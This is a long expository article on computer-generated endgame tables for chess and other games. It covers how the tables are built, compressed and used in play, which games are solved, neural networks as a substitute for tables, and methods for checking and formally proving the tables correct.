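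Depth to conversion is easier to compute than depth to mate. Ströhlein used it because it could save as many rounds as the longest win in the smaller endings, and because he thought players cared more about when they would win the piece than about the distance to mate. Depth to mate also makes it harder to process positions in order. If White's only winning move is a capture that leads to a mate in 10, the program must either wait until the right round to enter the position's depth, or enter a provisional depth early and lower it whenever it finds a faster win. Eugene Nalimov used the second method for his depth-to-mate tables, which cover every ending with up to six pieces.

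Depth to zeroing takes account of the fifty-move rule, under which a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The fastest route to mate may go longer than that without either, while a slower route includes a capture in time. A program that follows depth to mate can then miss the win because its opponent claims a draw. In endings without pawns, depth to zeroing and depth to conversion are the same.

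### The first tables

Bellman gave no results for chess in 1964. He predicted that within about ten years computers could handle chess endings with kings, pawns and one other kind of piece, and that checkers would be completely decidable, though checkers took until 2007.

Ströhlein produced the first computer-generated endgame tables. Haworth (2020) reports in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* that the computer scientist F. L. Bauer suggested the topic after hearing about backward analysis from two Dutch colleagues, one of them the former world chess champion Max Euwe. Ströhlein names another starting point, a program by Adriaan van Wijngaarden in which a spider hunts a fly across a web. Both move along the same threads, so the hunt is a board game with two pieces.

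In the thesis, Ströhlein explains why he worked backwards. King and rook against king has 64³ = 262,144 placements. White has about 18 moves on average and Black about 7, so the number of positions in a forward search grows by a factor of about 126 each time both sides move. After three moves by each side, the search has generated about two million positions, several times the number in the whole ending.

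The calculations ran between 1967 and 1969 on a TR4, a computer that had cost $2.5 million in 1964. A user had about 19,000 48-bit words of main memory, or 912,000 bits. A single set of positions in a four-piece ending needed 4,194,304 bits at one bit per position, so Ströhlein divided the set into 16 blocks, one for each square of the white king, and kept most of them on disc. He packed the possible squares of the white queen into the bits of a word, so that one machine instruction could process 32 positions at once. His wife Ingeborg, a computer scientist, worked out the details of the programming.

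| Ending | Longest win, in moves | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| King and queen against king | 10 | 6.5 minutes |
| King and rook against king | 16 | 9 minutes |
| King and rook against king and bishop | 18 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| King and rook against king and knight | 27 | 14 hours 16 minutes |
| King and queen against king and rook | 31 | 29 hours 9 minutes |

The length of a win is the number of moves to mate or to the capture of the defending piece. Ströhlein found that the chess books of the time were only partly right about the longest wins, even for three-piece endings. In the ending with queen against king, only one position takes the full ten moves, apart from its rotations and reflections. He estimated that a faster computer could handle between 2^25 and 2^28 positions. Five-piece chess, with 64^5/4 = 2^28 positions, was at the top of that range.

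Wu and Beal list Thompson among several people who later invented the method independently. According to Friedel, Thompson built the queen-against-rook table to settle a dispute with David Levy, an International Master, about whether such tables were feasible. The run took half a day on a mainframe at Bell Laboratories. It assigned each of more than 1.7 million positions a depth between 0 and 61 single moves, so the longest win takes 31 moves, matching Ströhlein's result. Friedel dates the table to the early 1980s, but it must be older, since Thompson demonstrated it in Toronto in 1977.

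### Memory and disc

When the table outgrows the computer's memory, the order in which the program reads it becomes important. A position's predecessors are scattered throughout the numbering, so looking them up means jumping from row to row. These jumps take little time in memory, but on a disc each one takes far longer than reading the next row in sequence.

Thompson saved memory by doing without counters. Black has up to 22 moves with a king and rook, so a counter would take five bits per position. Thompson's program instead stores sets of positions, using one bit per position in each set. In every round, it starts with the positions newly found to be lost for Black and works back one move to find positions where White can win by moving into them. It works back another move to find candidate positions where Black might be lost. It then tries every black move from each candidate and keeps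 the candidate only if all of them lead to known wins for White. This method generates some moves repeatedly but gives the same answer as counters.

For five pieces without pawns, a set takes 462 × 64³ = 121,110,528 bits, or 14.4 megabytes, which just fitted in the 16 megabytes of Thompson's machine in 1986. A set for six pieces is 64 times larger, at 924 megabytes, and did not fit in the roughly 250 megabytes the machine had by 1996. Thompson therefore rearranged the steps so that the program could read more of the data in sequence. One ending, with rook and bishop against bishop and knight, apparently still took three months. Even so, Thompson (1996) thought six-piece endings without pawns were "well within modest means", while those with pawns remained slightly out of reach.

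Before checking the candidates in each round, Thompson's program removed any that it already knew to be lost. This step was unnecessary because, as the programmer syzygy points out, there can't be any. From each candidate, Black can move to a position that White needs n moves to win. If the program already knew the candidate to be lost, every black move would lead to a faster win for White. The program therefore didn't need its running list of Black's losses. Syzygy also calculates that a computer with 48 megabytes of memory could have run the algorithm almost without jumping around on the disc if the positions were divided into slices according to the kings' squares.

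Wu and Beal combined Thompson's small sets with complete results. Their program stores the depths for both sides on disc and reads and writes them only in sequence. In memory it keeps a single set, with one bit per position. When computing depth to mate, it fills this set three times in each half of a round. The set first holds the positions that might be lost. The program then replaces these with the opponent's known wins, which it uses to check whether the positions are really lost. Finally, it fills the set with the predecessors of the new losses, from which it finds the opponent's next wins. About 15 megabytes are enough for five pieces without pawns, and the work takes hours on a modest computer. An earlier program by Steven Edwards, which recorded depth to mate for both sides, needed more than 89 days for one five-piece table on a personal computer of the early 1990s.

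### Compression

A finished table can be much smaller than the data used to build it. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Thompson's published tables contain only the positions with the weaker side to move. If White is the stronger side and it is White's turn, the program tries each of White's moves, looks up the resulting positions and picks the one where Black loses fastest. This halves the storage but takes up to 35 lookups instead of one when White has a king and queen. Edwards went back to storing positions with either side to move and introduced the word "tablebase" for the result.

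Compression also works better when some answers are much more common than others. White wins about 90 percent of queen-against-rook positions with White to move. A table that records only whether White wins needs one bit per row without compression, or 237 kilobytes for 1,892,352 rows. If the wins were scattered at random, the theoretical minimum would be −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits per row, or 111 kilobytes. The table can be smaller still because wins occur in long runs, since moving one piece by a square usually leaves the result unchanged. If a capture already settles the result, the program can look up the capture in a smaller table and ignore the row, so the builder can fill that row with whatever value compresses best.

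Depths vary more than results, so they take more space. A set of depth-to-mate tables for all seven-piece endings, computed in Moscow in 2012, takes 140 terabytes, or about 2.6 bits per position. The Syzygy tables for the same endings, completed in 2018 in a format designed by Ronald de Man, take 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. They are smaller partly because they record results and depth to zeroing instead of depth to mate. To look up one position, a program has to unpack the entries around it, so builders compress a table in small blocks that can be opened separately.

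## Using tables in play, and what to do when they grow too large

If the position on the board is in the finished table, a program can choose its move by looking up the positions one move ahead. If the board still has too many pieces for the table, the program searches ahead until captures bring the number down, then reads values from the table instead of estimating them.

### Lookup and look-ahead

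Lookup is simplest when the table contains depths. The program plays the move that wins fastest. If no move wins, it plays one that draws, and if every move loses, it plays the one that delays the loss longest.

A table that records only won, drawn or lost doesn't show how to make progress. With a king and queen against a bare king, most moves keep the win, so a program could move its queen back and forth forever and always be in a won position. For this reason, the Syzygy tables have two files for each ending. The program consults the first, which holds only results, throughout its search, and the second, which holds depth to zeroing, only for the position on the board.

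Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, combines table lookup with search. According to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of its documentation, the program first discards every move that would give away a win or a draw under the fifty-move rule. It then searches the remaining moves.

Lichess' *Op1*, an article from a free chess website about its newest tables, describes the steps of a lookup in a very large table. The server calculates the row number from the arrangement of the pieces, then uses repeated halving, as the schoolchild did with the list of squares, to find the compressed block that contains the row. It unpacks the block only as far as that row. Because these tables store a depth only if the side to move wins, the server guesses which side is winning before the lookup, and needs a second lookup if the guess is wrong or the position is a draw.

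When a position has too many pieces for the table, the search can mix stored values with estimates. In the following example, White is to move with eight pieces, and the table covers seven.

| White's move | Black's reply | Source of the value | Value for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a bishop | Not needed | Table | Draw |
| Advances a pawn | Takes the pawn | Table | Win |
| Advances a pawn | Takes a knight | Table | Win |
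| Advances a pawn | Moves the king | Estimate | +1.5 |

Black's best reply to the pawn move is the king move, so the pawn move is worth an estimated +1.5. White prefers that to a certain draw, but the estimate may be wrong. If an eight-piece table listed the last position as won too, the search would have proved a win for White. Lake, Schaeffer and Lu make the general point in *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations* that the result contains no error if every line of the search ends in a stored position, and that it becomes more accurate as the share of such lines grows.

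### How much stronger tables make a program

Tables help more in checkers than in chess. Checkers has only two kinds of piece, so every game reaches the same few classes of ending. Players must also capture when they can, which limits the number of continuations and lets a program search deeper. Lake and colleagues point out that a search can therefore reach stored positions while the game is still far from the endgame.

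The University of Alberta began developing the checkers program Chinook in 1989. In 1992 it challenged the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games in forty years. Its tables then covered all positions with up to seven pieces and some with eight, about 40 billion in total. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. For the 1994 rematch, the tables covered 148 billion positions. Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws, and Chinook took the title.

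By then, Chinook could usually determine the result of a game within its first ten moves. That result was usually a draw, and the tables give all drawn positions the same value even though some are much harder to defend than others. The programmers therefore had Chinook run a short search with the tables switched off to find the draws in which an opponent was most likely to go wrong. In a practice match in April 1994 against Derek Oldbury, who held the official human title, Chinook lost no games, drew nine and won three that it had earlier reported as draws.

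These matches don't show how much of Chinook's strength came from the tables, because the 1994 version also searched deeper than the 1992 version and had about twelve times as much stored opening knowledge.

Chess programmers have measured the effect of tables separately, by matching a program that has them against an identical copy that doesn't. They express the gain in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A player rated x points above an opponent can expect a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the points. Stockfish's *Useful data* gives the gain from six-piece tables for successive versions of the program, with a margin of error of at most 1.5 points in each case:

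| Stockfish versions | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | Between 14.5 and 16.5 |
| 12 to 14 | Between 7.2 and 11.1 |
| 15 | 2.7 |
| 17.1 | 1.3 |

Even the largest gain, 16.5 points, raises the expected score only from 50 to 52.4 percent. In the test of version 17.1, the difference after 50,000 games was too small to distinguish from zero. Seven-piece tables do little better. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, Uski (2025) reports someone else's test, in which 8.5 terabytes of tables, all held in memory, gained 1.8 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. Another reader objected that the test used six-piece tables, but Uski denied this.

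When tables still gave a large gain, their size made a clear difference. In a tournament between four copies of a development version of Stockfish 10, the copy with four-piece tables did no better than the copy with none, probably because the program could already play those endings well enough by searching. Five-piece tables added 9 points, and six-piece tables added another 11.

The gain fell sharply with version 12, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025), a forum discussion of the latest result, the programmer Jörg Oster replies that engines are now so strong that tables make no measurable difference. Guy Russo writes in another thread, *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), that the networks' training data included table results. If so, the program already contains some of the tables' content before it looks anything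 up.

The tables remain useful when someone needs a definite answer about one position. Since 2020, for example, the International Correspondence Chess Federation has let players use seven-piece tables to claim a win or a draw.

### Which games are solved

*Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) defines a game as strongly solved when the value of every reachable position is known, and weakly solved when the value of the opening position is known. A weak solution usually also includes a strategy that achieves this value from the opening.

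A weak solution takes far less work. To prove that White can at least draw, a program needs only one good move for White at each turn, but it must answer every move by Black. If each side always has ten moves and the game lasts 20 single moves, there are 10^20 lines of play, but White's strategy covers only 10^10 of them. Proving that the game is a draw also requires a strategy of the same size for Black.

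| Game | Year | Solution covers | Result from the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1988 | Opening position | First player wins |
| Nine men's morris | 1996 | Opening position | Draw |
| Awari | 2002 | Every position | Draw |
| Checkers | 2007 | Opening position | Draw |
| Othello | 2023 | Opening position | Draw |
| Connect Four, as a table | 2025 | Every position | First player wins |

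Awari is a game of sowing and capturing seeds, and its table contains about 889 billion positions. In nine men's morris, each player first places nine pieces on the board and then moves them. Ralph Gasser used tables built backward for the moving phase and searched forward through the placements until he reached positions in the tables.

Checkers researchers combined the same two methods on a larger scale. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes tables for all positions with nine pieces or fewer and for those with five pieces on each side. The researchers fitted 13 trillion positions into 148 gigabytes, or about 0.09 bits per position. To do so, they stored only results, since a byte of depth for each position would have taken 13 terabytes before compression. They also left out positions where either side could capture, because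 a program can work those out by playing the captures.

By 2007 the checkers tables covered all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, and a forward search connected them to the opening. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, so the tables hold about one in 13 million. After an early mistake, the players can reach a position whose value nobody knows.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns of six squares and try to line up four. Two people independently proved in 1988 that the first player can force a win, and later programs could find the best move in any position by searching. A complete table still seemed impractical until *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) presented one that covers all 4,531,985,219,092 positions. The computation took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory.

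Every move adds a disc, so a position with 20 discs can lead only to positions with 21. Böck's program starts with the full boards and works back one layer at a time. One pass is enough because no position can repeat during a game. The program stores each layer as a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the squares. Positions whose answers are the same from some point on share that part of the diagram, so one operation can process a huge number of positions at once. The finished table takes 89.6 gigabytes, or 0.16 bits per position.

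Of the seven possible first moves in Connect Four, only the middle column wins. Two others draw and four lose. Because the table doesn't record how many moves remain until the end of the game, Böck added a look-ahead search to find the fastest win. The search confirmed that the first player can win on the 41st move, counting both players' moves. This took 9.2 seconds with the table and 128 seconds without it.

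A solved game doesn't always need a table. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers a small game with 15,765,750 possible deals. A search finds the best move in about 0.4 milliseconds. Solving every deal took 92 minutes on 20 processor cores, or about 110,000 seconds of computing. Even with instant lookups, a table that took that long to build would save computing time only after about 276 million queries.

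The rules of a game can also make a simple table impossible. Under positional superko, a common rule in Go, a player may not recreate any earlier arrangement of the board. The legal moves then depend on the whole history of the game, so a table with one row per arrangement is not enough. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) therefore solves small boards by searching forward for proofs. The 5 × 5 board is solved, but the 6 × 6 board cannot yet be solved, and tournament games use a 19 × 19 board.

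### Chess tables in 2026

The chess tables are complete up to seven pieces. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof credits the set to Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man, the programmer known as syzygy. The next table shows how the set grows with each piece.

| Pieces | Endings | Positions | Growth in positions | Size of Syzygy files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 1.25 × 10^8 | 340 times | 4.3 megabytes |
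| 5 | 110 | 2.59 × 10^10 | 207 times | 980 megabytes |
| 6 | 365 | 3.79 × 10^12 | 146 times | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 1,001 | 4.24 × 10^14 | 112 times | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 2,520 | 3.82 × 10^16 | 90 times | 1.5 to 2 petabytes (estimate) |

Adding an eighth piece multiplies the total number of positions by 90. There are 2.5 times as many endings, because there are more combinations of pieces, and the average ending has 36 times as many positions. This average grows by a factor of 36, even though the extra piece has nearly 60 free squares, because larger endings more often contain identical pieces, which reduce the count. The files grow at about the same rate as the number of positions, since each position takes roughly a third of a bit.

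If the growth factor falls to about 75 for a ninth piece, the nine-piece set would need between 110 and 150 petabytes. That would fill up to 5,000 disk drives of 30 terabytes, compared with at most 67 for eight pieces.

In May 2026, syzygy's *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* presented a program that can build eight-piece tables on an ordinary computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. The first two finished tables were for endings that hardly ever occur, one with six knights and a king against a bare king and the other with four knights against two rooks. The second took 5 hours and 40 minutes and fills about 24 gigabytes, but it would be 48 times larger if none of its pieces were identical. The largest tables without pawns might take about 12 days each, and the largest with one pawn about a month. The largest single ending, with king, rook, bishop, knight and pawn against king, bishop and knight,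 has 87 trillion positions, according to a count by Kryukov that syzygy quotes in *Tablebase suggestion*.

The Syzygy project doesn't expect a complete set of tables before the end of 2030, and considers storing and distributing two petabytes of data a bigger obstacle than computing it.

Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas avoided most of this work by choosing a part of the eight-piece set that they could solve separately. Their tables, which Lichess put online, cover positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same column. Neither can promote unless someone captures first, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved. If another pawn promotes, the facing pair is still there, so the new position is in the same set. Without this restriction, a builder must solve 175 other eight-piece endings before solving rook and three pawns against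 rook and pawn.

Two pawns of opposite colours can stand on the board in 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways, and only 120 of these form a facing pair. The tables contain about 5 × 10^14 positions, 1.3 percent of the eight-piece total, yet they cover about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games, because all eight pairs of pawns face each other at the start and at least one pair often survives. The files take 63 tebibytes, or about 69 terabytes. Neither builder had a fast enough connection at home, so the data crossed the Atlantic on three hard drives.

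One position in these tables comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that only one move, a bishop retreat to the corner, would have saved the draw. The table now gives the answer at once. The same approach works for some nine-piece positions with two pairs of facing pawns, and Bourzutschky and Fiekas have computed those with no other pawns.

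The longest wins also grow with the number of pieces. The longest forced mate takes 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven. The longest eight-piece win found so far, which Bourzutschky discovered in 2021, takes 584 moves to reach a winning capture, promotion or mate. People had expected an eight-piece mate of about 1,000 moves. Some seven-piece wins go more than 510 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the fifty-move rule makes them draws in tournament play.

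### Networks in place of tables

When a table would be too large, a programmer can compute the answers for a sample of positions and train a neural network to estimate the rest. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs come close to the sample answers. Estimating the remaining answers this way resembles interpolation in the list of squares, but it is riskier in chess, where values change abruptly.

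Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried this for all of chess in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate the legal moves, which gave about 15 billion examples. A network with 270 million weights learned from these to predict the chance of winning after each move. In play, the program uses the network to score each legal move, without looking further ahead, and picks the move with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. At four bytes per weight, the network takes about 1.1 gigabytes, while Michie estimated that a table of all chess would need at least 10^45 bits.

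The network had trouble finishing games that it was winning easily. When many moves had a predicted chance of winning near 100 percent, it didn't follow a consistent plan from one turn to the next. The researchers had Stockfish choose the move when the network rated its top five moves all above 99 percent. A table of results without depths has the same weakness, but a builder can fix that by adding the depths. Stockfish's evaluations are estimates in most positions, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

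Small endings allow a stricter test, because an exact table shows whether each move preserves the result. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used such tables to test Leela Chess Zero, a program whose network learned by playing against itself. The network alone sometimes chose moves that threw away a win or a draw. Adding look-ahead removed many of these mistakes, but not all. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023) applied the same kind of test to both programs.

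A network can also be badly wrong about a position that a short search would settle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives an example in which the player to move can force mate with a capture that sacrifices the queen. The network gave that player a 12.3 percent chance of winning and an 82.3 percent chance of losing. After the capture, the predicted chance of winning rose to 100 percent, so looking one move ahead would have corrected the error.

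*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) gives the clearest measure of the gap between good play and a guaranteed win. It studies networks whose builders write the weights directly instead of training them. One network used general principles to play king and rook against king. It won from 61.79 percent of the 175,168 positions against an opponent who always made one particular best defence, but it could force mate against every defence from only 8.66 percent. For king and queen against king, the figure against every defence was 29.16 percent. When the builder replaced the principles with depths from a backward table, the network won from every position, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. Ströhlein found the same two maximums in the 1960s.

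The first two percentages differ so much because a best defence follows only one path through the game. A weaker defence may lead to positions where the network makes mistakes, and a test against a single perfect opponent never reaches those positions.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long win. If a network keeps the win on 99 percent of its moves and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing a 31-move win with queen against rook is 0.99^31, or about 73 percent. At 99.9 percent per move, the chance is about 97 percent. With a correct table, the chance is 100 percent however long the win is, because each entry holds against every defence.

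A programmer can restore the guarantee by storing a list of the positions that the network gets wrong. If the network is wrong about 1 percent of the 3,494,568 queen-against-rook positions, the list has about 35,000 entries. With 22 bits for the position number and 2 for the correct result, it takes about 105 kilobytes, compared with about 690 for a table of all the results at 1.58 bits each. The network also takes up space, so the saving depends on its size. But to compile the list, the programmer has to compare the network with the exact result for every position, which means building the whole table first. The list therefore saves storage but no computing, and nobody can compile one for the eight-piece endings that are still unsolved.

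## Checking a table that nobody understands

People can check an endgame table without understanding its moves. Each entry has to follow from the entries one move away, so a program that implements the rules can test the entries one at a time. This consistency check uses only ordinary forward moves, even though the program that built the table worked backwards.

### Testing each row against its neighbours

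For each row, the checking program generates the legal moves, looks up the positions they lead to, and compares the entry with what it finds.

| Entry | What the checking program has to find |
|---|---|
| Lost in 0 | The game has ended in defeat for the player to move |
| Won in n | At least one move leads to a lost position, and the lowest depth among these is n − 1 |
| Lost in n | Every move leads to a won position, and the highest depth among these is n − 1 |
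| Drawn | The game has ended in a draw, or no move leads to a lost position and at least one leads to a drawn position |

With queen against rook, White has up to 35 moves and Black up to 22, so checking all 3,494,568 rows takes at most about 100 million lookups. A modern computer can do that in under a minute.

In the six-position game, suppose the table lists C as won instead of lost in 2. The only move from C leads to B, which is won for the opponent, so C fails the check. D fails too, because its win depended on C being lost.

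Now suppose the table stores only results, and it lists E as won and F as lost. The player at E can move to F, which is lost for the opponent, so E passes the check. The player at F can only move to E, which is won for the opponent, so F passes too. The other rows don't depend on these two, so the whole table passes, even though E and F are actually drawn. Listing E as lost and F as won also passes, so three tables pass the check, but only the one that lists both positions as drawn is correct.

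Storing depths exposes the false entries. E could be won only because F is lost, so E's depth would have to be one more than F's. But F leads only to E, so F's depth would also have to be one more than E's. No two numbers satisfy both conditions.

A builder could easily make this kind of mistake. If the program misses the move from E to F, it finds only the move to D, marks E as lost in 4 and then marks F as won in 5. A check of the results alone would pass both rows, even with the correct list of moves. A check that includes depths would reject E, because the player there can hold out longer by moving to F, so E would have to be lost in 6.

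### Why depths are enough

If the checking program has the right rules, every legal position has a row, and every row passes the check with depths, then every result in the table is right.

To prove this for wins and losses, suppose some of these entries are false, and take a false one with the smallest depth, n. It can't be "lost in 0", because the program has confirmed from the rules that the game is over. If it is "won in n", some move leads to an entry "lost in n − 1". That entry is true because its depth is smaller, so the player can win by making the move. If it is "lost in n", every move leads to a won entry with a smaller depth. Those entries are all true, so the player loses. In each case the entry is true, which contradicts the assumption, so none of these entries can be false.

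The drawn rows are right because each player can keep moving from one drawn row to another, so neither side can force a win. The positions that the builder's program leaves unmarked are draws for the same reason.

The proof for wins and losses works with any number that must fall as the game approaches its end. In Connect Four, the number of empty squares falls with every move, so results alone are enough to check the complete table. The University of Alberta's checkers tables also store only results, but kings can move back and forth, so a check of those tables could miss a loop like the one between E and F.

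The check has to cover every row, because a single mistake can make many entries wrong but cause only one row to fail. If the builder wrongly treats the end of the game at A as a draw, the program marks all six positions as drawn. Four of those entries are wrong, but only A's row fails the check, because the other entries all follow from those of their neighbours.

Something similar happened with king and pawn against king. Zellner (1989) traced errors in published figures to one stalemate, which earlier analysts had wrongly thought White could avoid by promoting the pawn to something other than a queen. The mistake gave the wrong depth to the position before the stalemate and many earlier ones, affecting all the figures from wins in 1 to wins in 6.

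### Errors that the check can miss

*Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* (Hurd and Haworth, 2010) reviewed the errors people had made in building, storing and using endgame tables. Many occurred in places that a consistency check doesn't cover, or where the checking program shared the builder's mistake.

Faulty move rules are the clearest example of a mistake that a table and its check can share. Eugene Nalimov ran a separate check on each of his tables and found faults in some of them. But the check shared 80 percent of its code with the program that built the tables, so an error in that code could create a wrong entry and also keep the check from catching it. The remedy is for someone else to rebuild the table from the rulebook. When Jonathan Schaeffer's team compared its checkers tables with a completely independent computation, the team found errors in both. For the same reason, the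 chess tables in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* share no code or data with the network they were used to test.

Comparing counts takes less work than comparing every row, but it finds only the errors that change the count. Nalimov's tables and Christoph Wirth's agreed on the number of mutual zugzwangs, positions where each side would do worse if it had to move, in every ending with up to five pieces. Yet some of Wirth's depths were a single move too long, because his software assumed that the winning side always makes the capture that leads to a smaller ending. Whether a position is a mutual zugzwang depends on results, not depths, so comparing the counts could not reveal this fault.

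Counts are more useful for finding missing positions, because the checking program detects a missing position only if a legal move from another row leads to it. For king and rook against king, *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (Hurd, 2005) counts 175,168 legal positions with White to move and 223,944 with Black to move. The total, 399,112, matches the one in *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures over Finite Domains* (Janičić, Marić and Maliković, 2019).

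An error in a small table can cause errors in every larger table built on it. De Koning's program FEG at first failed to record checkmates as losses in endings where the longest win is a mate in 1, such as king and two knights against king. The fault affected seven four-piece tables and 35 five-piece tables, and spread to many of the six-piece tables that Marc Bourzutschky built with the program before he noticed it. A random sample would probably have missed the error, because by Hurd's count only 240 of the 13,660,584 positions with two knights and Black to move are checkmates. A sample of 1,000 has about a 2 percent chance of including one. Comparing checkmate counts would have revealed the fault immediately.

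Schaeffer pointed out that a check confined to one ending can't find errors inherited from smaller endings. The checking program has to follow captures into the smaller tables, and someone has to check those first.

Files can also become corrupted after the builder has checked them. Schaeffer's team ran into faults in processors, memory and discs, and added a checksum to each disc block. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and it almost always changes if the contents do. A matching checksum shows that a copy is the same as the original, but not that the original was right.

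Even this takes time for the largest tables. Lichess put 69 terabytes of partial eight-piece tables online, and reading them at 200 megabytes a second takes about four days. A full consistency check would have to look up around 30 moves for each of their 5 × 10^14 positions, which would take nearly six months at a billion lookups a second.

### Right tables, wrongly read

A program can also misread an undamaged file. In Nalimov's format, the deepest endings need two bytes per position and the others need one, but the lookup code can't detect which size a file uses. Users sometimes chose the wrong setting and got nonsense from a correct table. In the 2002 world championship for checkers programs, faulty lookup code caused KingsRow to lose a drawn game, which put it out of contention for the title.

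A program that treats depth to zeroing as depth to mate plays more strangely. Suppose White has a king on a1 and a queen on d7, Black has a king on a5 and a rook on g4, and White is to move. The queen can safely take the rook. The program doesn't take it, because the number after the capture counts the moves to mate with the queen, and this is larger than the number after a check, which counts only the moves to the capture. The program therefore keeps giving check and leaves the rook on the board.

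People make similar mistakes. Thompson's tables cover only positions with Black to move, so his software gave a position with White to move the depth of the position that followed, which is one less than the usual figure. Hurd and Haworth report that this nearly caused a systematic error in a book on endings by the grandmaster John Nunn. They recommend that each file include a description of its contents, including the kind of depth, the entry size and any limit on the number of moves.

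Omitted rules are harder to find, because every row can pass its check while the table describes a slightly different game. Almost all endgame tables leave out castling, a special move of the king and rook together. Nalimov, Haworth and Heinz (2001), in *Space-efficient indexing of endgame tables for chess*, name one exception, a program called RETRO. Castling is hardly ever still possible in an endgame, but it decides some composed problems, which the tables then get wrong. In his table for queen and pawn against queen, Thompson assumed that a pawn always promotes to a queen. He said so when he published it, and Lewis Stiller later traced an apparent error in the table to that assumption.

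If a table omits the fifty-move rule, the problem shows only when play from a position that the table lists as won ends in a draw. A builder can look for such positions by comparing the table with one that includes the rule. The comparison is unnecessary if even the longest win is short enough to avoid the rule. With queen against rook, for example, White can always mate within 35 moves from a won position, so the rule never changes the result.

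### Corrections to published tables

Several published results have needed correction. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, David Forthoffer, Lars Rasmussen and Sito Dekker published a correction for king and rook against king and bishop in 1989. It concerned five discrepancies with figures that Jaap van den Herik, Bob Herschberg and colleagues had published in 1988. *The KPK Endgame* (van Bergen and van der Storm, 1986) gave a correction for king and pawn against king.

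Van den Herik's group also had trouble with a six-piece ending in 1987. It had no tables for some of the smaller endings, so it used rules of thumb about who wins instead. The group warned readers about this, and a critic later found mistakes in the rules and the results.

A table with errors can still be useful. One Soviet table for queen and pawn against queen overlooked some draws and losses after the pawn promotes, but it helped the grandmaster David Bronstein win an adjourned game in 1975.

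Hurd and Haworth regard the errors as few and mostly temporary, and when they wrote, nobody had found one in Nalimov's finished tables. Some programming mistakes don't affect the answers. In May 2026, syzygy reported in *endgame table generation* that a small bug had stopped his program from choosing the most compressible value for certain rows. Every result was still correct, but fixing the bug made one file 20.6 percent smaller.

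### Proving a table from the rules

When two tables disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is right. A formal proof can show which entries are correct by deriving them from the rules of chess. The proof's author writes definitions and statements in a proof assistant, a program whose small core, the kernel, checks every step of the reasoning.

Hurd did this for all endings with up to four pieces and no pawns. Hurd needed about 60 definitions for the rules, leaving out pawns and castling. One definition allows a rook to move to any other square in its row or column, and another requires that no piece stand in between. Hurd also had to state that every piece is on the board, because without that condition the definitions would describe chess on an infinite board.

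The definition of a loss needs similar care. A stalemated player has no legal moves, so it is trivially true that every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Hurd's definition therefore requires a lost position to have at least one legal move unless it is checkmate.

Hurd stored whole sets of positions as binary decision diagrams, the same structure that made the Connect Four table possible, and proved each set correct from the one before, because proving each entry separately would have been impractical. The work took 83 million steps in the kernel and just over five hours on a 2005 computer. The results agree with Nalimov's, but the proof relies on the separate program that calculated the diagrams.

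The proof assistant also prevented Hurd from stopping the calculation too early, a mistake that a builder could make. With king, queen and rook against king, White can always mate within six moves, and the calculation found no new wins after that. But Black may be able to take the queen, and White can then need up to 16 moves to mate with king and rook. Longer wins could in principle have entered the table through such captures, so Hurd had to continue to 16 moves before he could prove that six were enough.

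These diagrams become too large with more pieces. Hurd and Haworth thought it more promising to prove that the program that builds the table is correct, although this took too much work at the time. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*, a project from 2023, gives such a proof for games with a finite number of positions and computable backward moves. Its four main theorems establish that the table lists a position as a win of a given depth, or as a draw, exactly when it is one in the game. The proof assumes that the data structure holding the entries works.

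The programmer tested the method on an old Roman game in which three hunters try to surround a bear. He expected it to be impractical for chess positions with more than about four pieces. There seems to be no newer verified generator, so the seven-piece tables still depend on ordinary checks.

### A strategy proved for every board

Janičić and colleagues proved the correctness of a strategy instead of a table. The strategy, for king and rook against king, closely follows one by the computer scientist Ivan Bratko. The rook confines the black king to a rectangle, called its room, whose size is its length plus its width. White plays the first available kind of move in the following list, subject to conditions that keep the rook safe and avoid stalemate.

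| What White does | Positions where it applies |
|---|---|
| Gives mate | 1,512 |
| Prepares mate on the next move | 4,676 |
| Moves the rook to shrink the room | 116,504 |
| Moves the king towards the critical square, next to the rook on the black king's side | 16,180 |
| Moves the king while keeping the room the same | 3,344 |
| Brings the rook beside the white king | 32,520 |
| Moves the rook to a safe edge | 432 |

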